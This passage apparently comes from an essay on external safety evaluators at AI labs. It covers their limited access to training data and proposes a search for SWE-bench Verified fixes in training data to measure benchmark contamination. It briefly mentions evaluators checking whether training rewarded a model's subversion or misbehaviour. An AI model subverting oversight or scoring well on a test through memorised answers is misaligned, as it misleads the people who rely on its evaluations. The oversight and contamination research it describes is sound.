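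- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics find this too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise acknowledges that nobody has settled what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

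Some of these evaluators might be able to search training data for benchmark tasks, but their announced assignments concern safety and don't include such a search. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as offering assessors training and evaluation data where an assessment needs them. Apollo Research will see "relevant training data" to find out whether training rewarded subversion. METR will see records of the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, which it could use to check whether any of those tasks came from a benchmark, but not what the model read earlier in its training. It is unclear whether METR's access at Anthropic extends to the text that models train on.

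A contamination check would be a small addition to this work. The evaluator could search the training data for the 500 human fixes in SWE-bench Verified and publish how many it found, along with the model's pass rates on the tasks whose fixes it found and on the rest. That would replace the estimate of c with a count and reveal almost nothing about how the company trains its models. But Anthropic says it may need to keep training information confidential, so both sides should agree before the search that the evaluator may publish these numbers whatever they are.

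The difference between the two pass rates would still not measure memory exactly, because the tasks missing from the training data may be harder. An evaluator with access to saved versions of the model could test one from before the fixes entered the data and one from after. If the score rose more on the tasks with those fixes than on equally hard tasks whose fixes never entered the data, memory would be the most likely reason. The search could also miss a fix that had been rewritten or translated into another programming language, so a count of zero would be weaker evidence than a count of 300.
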